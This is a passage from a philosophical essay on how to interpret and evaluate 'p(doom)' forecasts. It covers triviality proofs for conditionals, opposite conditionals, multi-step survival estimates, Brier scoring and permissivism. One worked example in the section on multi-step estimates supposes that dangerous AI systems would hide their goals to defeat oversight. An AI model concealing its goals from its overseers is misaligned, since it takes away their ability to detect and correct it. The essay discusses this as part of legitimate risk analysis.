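3. P(A→C|C) = P(C|A and C) = 1. By conditionalisation, the left side is what Ana's credence in A→C would be if she learned C. Stalnaker's thesis would still apply to her, and she would then be certain of C on the supposition of A.
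4. P(A→C|not-C) = P(C|A and not-C) = 0, by the same reasoning for not-C.
5. P(A→C) = 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.2, from lines 2, 3 and 4.
6. So 0.4 = 0.2, from lines 1 and 5.

The argument doesn't depend on Ana's particular figures. Whenever A leaves both C and not-C possible, the premises imply that P(C|A) equals P(C). Supposing that someone builds advanced AI could then never change the probability of catastrophe, which is why philosophers call the argument a triviality proof.

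The attempt to find a set of futures with a weight of 0.4 fails at line 4. Suppose Ana learns that there will be no catastrophe. The remaining futures had a total weight of 0.8, and those in which the conditional was true had a weight of 0.2, so its probability should now be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. But she should now give catastrophe a probability of 0 given that someone builds advanced AI, because she knows it won't happen.

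The difficulty remains even if we give up Stalnaker's thesis. Goldstein and Santorio present a variant of a proof by Richard Bradley that needs only the weaker principle that anyone who is certain of C and has not ruled out A should be certain of "If A, then C". With the other premises, this implies that "If A, then C" is always at least as probable as C. Ana gives 0.8 to there being no catastrophe, so she would have to give at least 0.8 to "If someone builds advanced AI, there will be no catastrophe", but she gives it only 0.6.

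Similar proofs exist for "must" and "might". In one of Goldstein and Santorio's examples, a burglar who has watched a house for hours is confident that it is empty but not that it must be empty, since a quiet resident could be inside. The corresponding proof would rule out this sensible combination, so the problem seems to come from a wider class of expressions than conditionals. Many philosophers still want to save some version of Stalnaker's thesis. Willer observes in *Credences for strict conditionals* that the thesis remains appealing at least for conditionals whose parts contain no modals or further conditionals.

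### Which premise to give up

Adams and Dorothy Edgington deny that such conditionals express propositions. On their view, Ana's 40 percent is how confident she is in catastrophe when she supposes that the if-clause is true. It is not the weight of any set of futures, so averaging over C and not-C need not yield it.

Ciardelli and Ommundsen defend this view with a fair die that has landed out of sight. "If it landed low, it was a two" seems one third likely, where the low numbers are 1, 2 and 3. The conditional is certain given that the number was even, because 2 is the only low even number, and it has a probability of 0 given that the number was odd. Odd and even are equally likely, so the law of total probability implies that the conditional is one half likely. The first three judgements all seem right, so Ciardelli and Ommundsen conclude that the law fails. In Ana's case they would accept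 lines 1, 3 and 4 of the proof and reject line 2.

They also have an argument that doesn't involve probabilities. A person is in a position to accept "If A, then C" when she has ruled out every possibility in which A is true and C is false. The material conditional is the only proposition accepted in exactly those circumstances, so if accepting the conditional meant accepting a proposition, it would have to be that one. But Ana's probability for the material conditional is 0.7. If conditionals don't express propositions, however, it is harder to explain what they contribute to longer sentences, such as "Either the laboratories are bluffing or, if they succeed, we are all in danger." Expressivists about "probably" have the same difficulty.

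Kratzer's solution is that, grammatically, "if" restricts the possibilities that another expression in the sentence ranges over, rather than joining two sentences to make a third. In "If someone builds advanced AI, catastrophe is 40 percent likely", the "if" clause limits "40 percent likely" to the futures in which someone builds advanced AI. The sentence is then correct for Ana because P(C|A) = 0.4. It contains no smaller sentence A→C with a probability of its own, so Lewis's proof doesn't apply.

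The book's title has no expression for the "if" clause to restrict, so Kratzer supplies a silent "must". The title then means that everyone dies in all the open futures in which anyone builds advanced AI. Given Ana's information, this is false, because three fifths of those futures, by weight, contain no catastrophe. Yet when Ben asks how likely it is that everyone dies if anyone builds it, Ana answers "40 percent". Kratzer can explain this answer, since the "if" clause can restrict "how likely" in Ben's question. But suppose Ben asks, "How likely is it that Yudkowsky and Soares are right about that?" Ana would still say 40 percent, and Kratzer can't explain this answer in the same way, because the question has no "if" clause.

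Yalcin and Moss treat a conditional as a constraint on an information state or on a person's credences. In Yalcin's domain semantics, an information state accepts the title if everyone dies in every future that remains once we add that someone builds advanced AI. For Moss, the content of the title, in the simplest case, is the set of probability measures m with m(C|A) = 1, and the content of the 40% version is the set with m(C|A) = 0.4. These are not sets of possible worlds, so the premise that the conditional expresses a fixed proposition is false on this view. Ana accepts the 40% version but not the title. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept the title, at least if they are speaking loosely.

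Andrew Bacon and others, following Bas van Fraassen, hold that a conditional expresses a proposition, but that which proposition it expresses depends on the evidence. On this view, "If someone builds advanced AI, there will be a catastrophe" expresses one proposition given Ana's present evidence and another once she has learned that there will be no catastrophe. Stalnaker's thesis can then hold both before and after she learns this, but for a different proposition each time. Lewis's proof then fails because lines 1 and 2 are about the present proposition, while the zero in line 4 is the probability of the later one.

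Ciardelli and Ommundsen object with a version of the die example in which a friend, Alice, guesses that if the number was low, it was a two. It seems natural to say that the probability that Alice is right is 1/3, and that it is 1 given that the number was even. If Alice expressed a single proposition, the second probability could be at most 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. To get 1, our supposing that the number was even would have to change what Alice had already said. They admit that this objection is not conclusive, since a relativist might accept that each hearer assesses a different proposition.

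Goldstein and Santorio add the familiar objection about disagreement. If Alice and Bob give different credences to "If it's raining in Melbourne, it's raining in Sydney too", they seem to be assessing the same claim.

They keep the meaning of the conditional fixed and give up conditionalisation instead. In their theory, each possibility is a sequence of futures, with the first followed by the others as fallbacks. The conditional "if A, then C" is true in a sequence if C is true in the first future where A is true. If we treat Ana's three groups as three futures, the sequences that start with a catastrophe have a weight of 0.2, and the conditional is true in all of them. The sequences that start with nobody building advanced AI have a weight of 0.5. In 40 percent of that weight, the catastrophe comes before the other future with advanced AI, so the conditional is true there too, which adds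 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The total is 0.4, as Stalnaker's thesis requires.

When Ana learns that there will be no catastrophe, ordinary conditionalisation discards only the sequences that start with one and gives the conditional a probability of 0.25. Under Goldstein and Santorio's rule, she also removes the catastrophe wherever it is a fallback, which gives the correct answer of 0. The two rules agree on sentences without conditionals or modals. Goldstein and Santorio's rule seems open to a common objection to giving up conditionalisation, which is that a bookmaker could offer Ana a series of bets that lose her money whatever happens.

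### Opposite conditionals on a riverboat

The sentence "If Pete called, he won" in Bennett's dialogue with Winifred comes from a story by Allan Gibbard. Sly Pete is playing poker against Mr Stone. Pete must either fold or call, which means matching Stone's bet and comparing hands. Zack has seen Stone's hand and signalled its contents to Pete. Jack has seen both hands and knows that Pete's is worse. Zack and Jack leave before Pete decides.

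Zack later says, "If Pete called, he won," because he knows that Pete knew Stone's hand and would have called only if his own was better. Jack says, "If Pete called, he lost," because he knows that Pete had the losing hand. Both have good reasons, and neither believes anything false about the game. Someone who hears both statements can work out that Pete folded.

Zack and Jack disagree in the sense of noncotenability, because nobody who leaves it open that Pete called could accept both conditionals. But neither of them seems to be wrong. If their conditionals expressed incompatible propositions, at least one would be false, and the case is too evenly balanced for us to say which. Adams' thesis explains why both seem right. The probability that Pete won, on the supposition that he called, is close to 1 given what Zack knows and close to 0 given what Jack knows. Once they share what they know,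 both can conclude that Pete didn't call, and they have nothing left to dispute.

Contextualists usually reply that each man is talking about his own information, so both speak truly. Ciardelli and Ommundsen therefore describe a simpler case with only one speaker. Alice, Bea and Carla have each drawn a marble from an urn that held one red, one blue and one yellow. Alice drew red, Bea drew blue and Carla drew yellow, but each can see only her own marble. An onlooker says, "If Carla did not draw yellow, she drew blue." Alice can fully accept this because she knows Carla didn't draw red, while Bea can fully reject it because she knows Carla didn't draw blue. If the onlooker expressed a proposition, it would be true in every possibility that Alice leaves open and false in every one that Bea leaves open. But both women leave open what actually happened, so the proposition would have to be both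 true and false there, which is impossible.

Disputes about AI could have the same structure. Suppose Cora knows that the only company able to build advanced AI won't build it without a proven method of controlling it. She says, "If they build it, we will be safe." Dev has discovered that no such method exists, and says, "If they build it, we will all die." Their evidence together implies that the company won't build it, even though Cora sounds like an optimist and Dev like a pessimist. They should tell each other their reasons before arguing about whose conditional is right.

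One person can also have grounds for both conditionals. In Moss's example, Jill stands on the roof of an office building. You saw a few hours ago that there was no safety net, so you can say that if Jill jumps, she will probably die. But you know that Jill likes thrills and has no wish to die, so she would jump only if someone had put up a net. You can then also say that if she jumps, she will probably live. Moss thinks the right thing to say depends on whether you are considering the question of the net or of Jill's state of mind, and her contextual partitions allow for this.

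The difference can be large. Suppose Dev is only 80 percent sure that there is no method of control. He thinks the company is 90 percent likely to build advanced AI if it has a method and 10 percent likely if it has none, and that catastrophe will follow if and only if it builds without one. The probability that the company builds advanced AI is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the probability that it builds without a method is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The conditional probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.08/0.26, or about 31 percent. But if Dev starts by considering whether a method exists, he will say that there is probably none and that building advanced AI without one means catastrophe, so the conditional statement will seem 80 percent likely.

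Ciardelli and Ommundsen treat judgements of this kind as mistakes, because people reach them by averaging over the possible answers to a question, which isn't valid for conditionals. If they are right, 31 percent is the correct figure. It is certainly the one Dev should adopt if he hears that the company has gone ahead. But the 80 percent is useful to a government considering whether to order the company to build advanced AI at once, with or without a method. Under such an order, the company's caution would no longer offer any protection, and the risk would be 80 percent. A figure for the danger "if they build it" can therefore mislead policymakers unless the forecaster explains why the company is assumed to be building it.

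### Estimates with several steps

Ben's 1 percent is consistent with many pairs of estimates. He may agree with Ana that there is a 50 percent chance that someone will build advanced AI, but think there is only a 2 percent chance that catastrophe would follow. Or he may accept her conditional probability of 40 percent, but think there is only a 2.5 percent chance that anyone will build advanced AI.

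Forecasters often split the question into more than two steps. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails, and they describe two ways in which each could fail:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
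- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They count near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as destruction, and look ahead a few thousand years, so their totals are not comparable with Ana's figure for extinction by 2100. They assign each of the four steps a probability of failure given that all the earlier ones have failed, and multiply these probabilities to get the probability of destruction. This calculation uses only the conditional probabilities of ordinary propositions, so Lewis's proof does not affect it.

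They work out the result for several imaginary forecasters. The figures for each story in this table are the chances that it saves humanity if the stories above it have failed:

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
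| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

Differences at each step multiply, so the pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Their probabilities of survival, about 34 percent and 99.99 percent, differ by a factor of less than three. Even small uncertainties compound, so a forecaster who can say only that each step has a 40 to 60 percent chance of failing ends up with a risk anywhere from 2.6 to 13 percent.

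Cappelen and colleagues think that the risk is significant, at least 5 percent or so, and that the strong optimist's confidence is unjustified. Someone who gives the two plateaus together at most an 80 percent chance of saving humanity is left with at least a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk under 5 percent, she has to be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight would then succeed. They argue that sceptics should have to defend such figures one story at a time, instead of only finding fault with stories of destruction.

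This is a fair demand, but the total also depends on how many stories there are. If the moderate optimist added a fifth way to survive and gave it a 50 percent chance as well, the risk would fall from 6.25 to about 3.1 percent, even if she had learned nothing new about AI. Cappelen and colleagues allow for an extra category of other survival stories, though they doubt it would vindicate the strong optimist. People with no firm opinion about a step may well give it a figure near 50 percent, so the more steps they have to consider, the smaller the risk will seem.

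Forecasters who forget the suppositions can also make the opposite mistake. The last question is how likely oversight is to fail when the AI is extremely powerful and has goals that would lead it to destroy humanity. Suppose the moderate optimist thinks that oversight would fail half the time in general, but 80 percent of the time against such systems, because they would try to hide their goals. Her total should then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10 percent, instead of the 6.25 percent she would get by using her general figure.

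Forecasters can even give the same total and disagree at every step. Suppose Cora has the alignment fan's figures, and Dev has the same four figures in reverse order:

| Chance of saving humanity if the earlier stories fail | Cora | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 40% |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 50% |
| Alignment | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 40% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 21.6% | 21.6% |

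Cora and Dev have the same p(doom), but they disagree about the probabilities behind it. Cora thinks extremely powerful AI is 72 percent likely to arrive (0.9 × 0.8) and 30 percent likely to destroy humanity if it does (0.5 × 0.6). Dev thinks it is 30 percent likely to arrive and 72 percent likely to destroy humanity if it does. He would call the second premise of the argument probable, and she would call it improbable. If they learned only that extremely powerful AI had arrived, Cora's p(doom) would rise to 30 percent and Dev's to 72 percent.

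## The senses in which a forecaster can be mistaken

Cora and Dev arrived at the same 21.6 percent by different routes, so two critics who called their figure wrong might have quite different complaints. The same goes for Ana's 20 percent. Someone who says that she is mistaken could mean any of these things:

- Her statement "There is a 20 percent chance of extinction" is false.
- Her credence is far from the outcome, counting extinction as 1 and survival as 0.
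- Her evidence does not support a credence of 0.2.
- Her credence does not fit with her other credences.

Whether the statement can be false depends on what it means, and contextualists, relativists, expressivists and Moss all disagree about its meaning. The other criticisms are about the credence itself, and they make sense on any of those theories.

### Passing one test and failing another

A gambler dreams that a fair coin will land heads, wakes up 95 percent confident that it will, and is right. His credence was close to the outcome, but he had no evidence for his confidence. A passenger gives her flight a one-in-a-million chance of crashing, and it crashes. She had excellent evidence for her credence, but it was almost as far from the outcome as possible.

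A forecaster's probability statement can be false even when her evidence supports her credence. *A Tale of Two Epistemologies?* (Hájek and Lin 2017) gives the case of someone who is 70 percent confident that the objective chance of rain tomorrow is 1 and 30 percent confident that it is 0. Perhaps she knows that a storm is bound either to hit the town or to miss it. Her credence in rain is therefore 0.7, which could be exactly right for her evidence. But if she said "The chance of rain is 70 percent" and meant the objective chance, she would be certain that her statement was false.

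Now suppose that Ana's evidence does support 20 percent for extinction by 2100, but that she also gives 25 percent to extinction by 2050. Her two figures are inconsistent, because extinction by 2050 is also extinction by 2100 and so cannot be more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls the rule she has broken No Drop.

Credences can also be coherent without any support. As Hájek and Lin point out, a person can obey all the rules of probability and still be highly confident that he is the victim of an evil demon. A man who is 99 percent sure that AI will kill everyone next Tuesday, and 1 percent sure that it won't, is coherent too. If a p(doom) only had to fit with its owner's other credences, as the Cosmos Institute essay claims, nobody could fault his forecast until Tuesday had passed.

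### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a credence is from the outcome. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between a credence c and the outcome v, where v is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

penalty = (c − v)²

A lower penalty is better. Ana's and Ben's penalties are:

| | If AI causes extinction by 2100 | If it does not |
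|---|---|---|
| Ana (0.2) | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Ben (0.01) | (0.01 − 1)² = 0.9801 | (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001 |

Neither of them knows which column will apply, but each can work out what penalties to expect by weighting the columns with their own credences. Ana's expectations are:

Ana's penalty: 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16

Ben's penalty: 0.2 × 0.9801 + 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.1961

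Ben's expectations are:

Ana's penalty: 0.01 × 0.64 + 0.99 × 0.04 = 0.046

Ben's penalty: 0.01 × 0.9801 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0099

Each expects the other's score to be worse by 0.0361, the square of the difference between 0.2 and 0.01. Given their own probability, each therefore has a reason to call the other's figure worse. Yet Ana also thinks it 80 percent likely that Ben will get the better score. His score will be better by 0.0399 if humanity survives, and hers will be better by 0.3401 if it doesn't.

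*Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle* (2013) states that, for a large family of inaccuracy measures that includes the Brier score, the further someone's credences are from yours, the more inaccurate you should expect them to be. This holds for any two people with different coherent credences, so Ana's expectation that Ben will do worse is no sign that she has found a flaw in his reasoning. Forecasters with credences of 0.20 and 0.21 would also expect each other to do worse, by 0.0001 on the Brier score.

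The result also depends on the measure. If the penalty were the plain difference between credence and outcome, rather than its square, Ana would expect a penalty of 0.32 for her own figure and only 0.206 for Ben's. She would expect the lowest penalty from a credence of 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives a more extreme example, in which exactly one of three things must happen. On this measure, someone who gives each of them 1/3 gets a total penalty of 4/3, while someone who absurdly gives each of them 0 gets only 1, whichever one happens.

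Philosophers mostly use measures of accuracy that are "strictly proper", which means that anyone with coherent credences expects her own to score best. One argument for requiring this is that some possible evidence would make a credence of, for example, 0.2 the only rational one. In that case, a good measure should not give someone whose credence is 0.2 a reason to change it.

### Whether two credences can both be accurate

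In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and distinguishes estimates from guesses. A guess is either right or wrong, but an estimate is better the closer it is to the actual value. If the proposition is that the top card of a shuffled pack is a spade, 1/4 is a good estimate, though the only sensible guesses are 1 and 0.

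Joyce uses this idea to explain what is wrong with incoherence. Suppose Ana gives 0.2 to extinction and 0.9 to survival, which add up to more than 1. Her total Brier penalty will be 1.45 if extinction happens and 0.05 if it does not. With 0.15 and 0.85, the penalties would be 1.445 and 0.045, which are lower in both cases. She can discover this defect before the outcome is known and without knowing anything about AI.

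Ana's and Ben's actual credences are both coherent, but it is harder to say whether they preclude each other's accuracy. If accuracy comes in degrees, we need a cut-off for calling a credence accurate. With a cut-off of 0.05, both are accurate if humanity survives and neither is if it dies out. With a cut-off of 0.01, they can never both be accurate, but only because Ana's credence is inaccurate in either case, whatever Ben's is. MacFarlane's working test for disagreement had the same fault in the case of Mary, Tom and the flies.

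Ana's credence and Ben's cannot each be more accurate than the other, but the same is true of any two rival estimates, including two nearly correct estimates of the number of sweets in a jar.

Hájek proposes that credences should be judged against objective chance. As *Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle* presents his thesis, chance stands to credence as truth stands to full belief. On this view, if extinction has an objective chance at all, Ana's and Ben's credences cannot both be perfect, because they differ. But the thesis has a strange consequence for the woman waiting for the storm. She knows that the chance of rain is either 1 or 0, so she knows that her credence of 0.7 doesn't match it, yet on the Brier measure she should expect any other credence to be less accurate.

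One could also judge a credence by how well it matches the support that the person's own evidence gives the proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this view under the name "evidential proportionalism". Ana and Ben can both meet this standard with different figures if their evidence differs, but if they have the same evidence, they can both meet it only if that evidence supports more than one figure.

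In an argument, evidence matters more than scores. MacFarlane suggests that accuracy is what a speaker has to demonstrate when someone challenges her assertion. Ana cannot demonstrate a good Brier score before 2100, so if Ben challenges her forecast now, she has to defend it with evidence.

### How little one outcome shows

Even in 2101, survival would be weak evidence about whose figure was better. Suppose Dev now trusts both figures equally. Ben gave survival 99 percent and Ana gave it 80, so survival would favour Ben's figure by a factor of 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, and Dev's confidence in it should rise from 50 to about 55 percent. Extinction would favour Ana's figure by a factor of 0.20/0.01, or 20, which would justify about 95 percent confidence in it, but Dev would not be alive to update.

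About 14 independent survivals, each with the same pair of forecasts, would favour Ben as strongly as one extinction would favour Ana. If both forecasters spread the risk evenly over the 74 years remaining before 2100, each year without extinction favours Ben by a factor of only about 1.003. Survival to 2030 would therefore be hardly any evidence against the pessimists.

Weather forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of AI catastrophe. If one forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of rain on each of 500 days and another gives 1 percent, the first forecast implies about 100 rainy days and the second about five. Anyone can count the rainy days to see which figure fits better, without knowing how either forecaster arrived at it.

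### Whether anyone can measure the skill

In an essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions can't make up for the lack of repeated extinctions on which to test their predictions. Suppose someone who has called many elections correctly announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We would not believe them, because predicting elections is too unlike predicting aliens for skill at one to be much evidence of skill at the other. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction caused by AI is just as unlike anything on which forecasters have a record.

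Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, in practice, no one could detect from a forecaster's record a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same, except that G reports 1 percent for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different sets of events. Each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better Brier score, or a hundred million for the logarithmic score, another common measure.

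Those numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck obscures the tiny difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts are enough on the Brier score. If all the events also have true probabilities below 1 percent, about a thousand are enough. Most people's records contain fewer than that, but an organised tournament could collect that many.

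Ana and Ben are much further apart than F and G. If Ana habitually gave 20 percent to things that happen one time in a hundred, her answers to a few dozen questions would probably show it. The difficulty with rare events is therefore serious when choosing between 1 percent and one in a million, Narayanan and Kapoor's example, but much less serious when choosing between 20 percent and 1 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring inflates the figures. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0 to something that then happens, so they think it rational for a forecaster with only a rough range in mind to report the higher end. But the logarithmic score is strictly proper, so she gets the best expected score by reporting her average. If she is torn equally between 0.1 and 5 percent, she should report about 2.5 percent. This is 25 times the lower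 figure, but the rules of probability require it whether or not her forecast is scored.

Another obstacle is having to wait until 2100 to score the forecasts. Researchers have tried to avoid this wait with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It worked as well as ordinary scoring for questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it may deal with the delay, but object that it assumes forecasters can get closer to the truth by working harder and have no easier way to predict one another's answers. The medians of the 2022 tournament are now public, so a forecaster could repeat them.

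A more promising reply is to score people on related questions that will be settled soon. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the risk of AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the loss of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest disaster at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050.

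Questions about smaller disasters can be more informative than the final outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that an AI accident that kills a thousand people by 2030 is 50 percent likely if advanced AI is hard to control and 10 percent likely if it is easy to control. The absence of such an accident would favour easy control by a factor of 1.8 (0.9/0.5), whereas survival until 2100 would favour Ben over Ana by a factor of only 1.24.

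They do have to agree beforehand on what the accident would show. Ben might think it would make extinction less likely, because governments would finally act. We also don't know whether people who are good at short-range forecasts are good at long-range ones. According to Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser found no good data on long-range forecasters.

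### Whether the evidence allows more than one figure

Suppose Ana and Ben share all their evidence, and she still gives a probability of 20 percent while he gives 1 percent. They might both have reasoned well. One argument for this is that people disagree about the mechanisms at work in AI, whereas astronomers who disagree about an asteroid accept the same physics, so new measurements push them towards the same figure. One account of AI is that systems with the wrong goals will overpower us, and another is that institutions will adapt and keep them in check. If both accounts predicted everything that has happened so far equally well, the evidence gives no reason to prefer either.

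Bayes' rule makes the point precisely:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if extinction is coming, divided by its probability if it is not. If the ratio is 1, Ana stays at odds of 1 to 4 and Ben at 1 to 99. If they both accept that a new finding has a ratio of 10, Ana goes to about 71 percent and Ben to about 9 percent, but her odds are still about 25 times his.

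Some findings might move Ana's and Ben's estimates further apart. If a new AI system finds thousands of unknown security flaws, Ana may see a dangerous ability, while Ben may see a chance to repair the flaws. More evidence brings their estimates together only if they agree on whether it raises or lowers the risk and there is enough of it to make them both nearly certain.

We can't safely assume that the rival accounts have made the same predictions so far. People who argue about AI risk appeal to claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and some of those claims have already turned out better than others. If the accounts had made the same predictions, that would explain why evidence does not bring Ana and Ben into agreement. But it would not show that both started from a reasonable place, since the man who is sure about next Tuesday may also have an account that fits everything up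 to Monday.

If the Uniqueness Thesis is true, at least one of Ana and Ben has misjudged the evidence they share, and both have if the one rational credence is, say, 6 percent. The relevant version of the thesis, which *Plausible Permissivism* calls Personal Uniqueness, applies to everyone who has the evidence. Someone could reject it and still hold that only one credence is rational for Ana, given her own way of weighing evidence.

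A common argument for uniqueness is that if the evidence permitted both 20 percent and 1 percent, Ana's choice between them would be arbitrary, and she might as well toss a coin or take a pill that gave her Ben's credence. Permissivists can reply with the Brier calculation. Given Ana's own credence, Ben's figure has an expected Brier score 0.0361 worse than hers, so she has a reason to keep her figure even if his is equally rational. This explains why she should not switch but not why she should have started with that figure, so the worry about arbitrary starting points remains. *Plausible Permissivism* argues that this worry and the other usual motivations for uniqueness either misunderstand the permissive view or assume what they are meant to prove.

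Permissivists have to say how wide a range of probabilities the same evidence permits. *A new argument for uniqueness about evidential support* objects that they have concentrated on finding a single counterexample to uniqueness and neglected this question. If the evidence about AI permits both 1 percent and 20 percent, it may also permit 60 percent, or one in a million, and at some point saying that the evidence permits a figure is no longer much of a defence of it. If permissivists can justify limits that include both Ana's and Ben's figures, neither forecaster has to change their figure after they share their evidence. Each can accept that the other has reasoned well and still expect the other's figure to score worse.

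On another view, the evidence supports a range instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how philosophers use a set of credence functions to represent the state of mind of someone who is "less than 60% sure" of rain and no more definite than that. If the shared evidence supports only "somewhere between 0.5 and 30 percent", then everyone who has it should have that same indefinite credence. Ana and Ben would both be mistaken, because each has given a more precise figure than the evidence supports.
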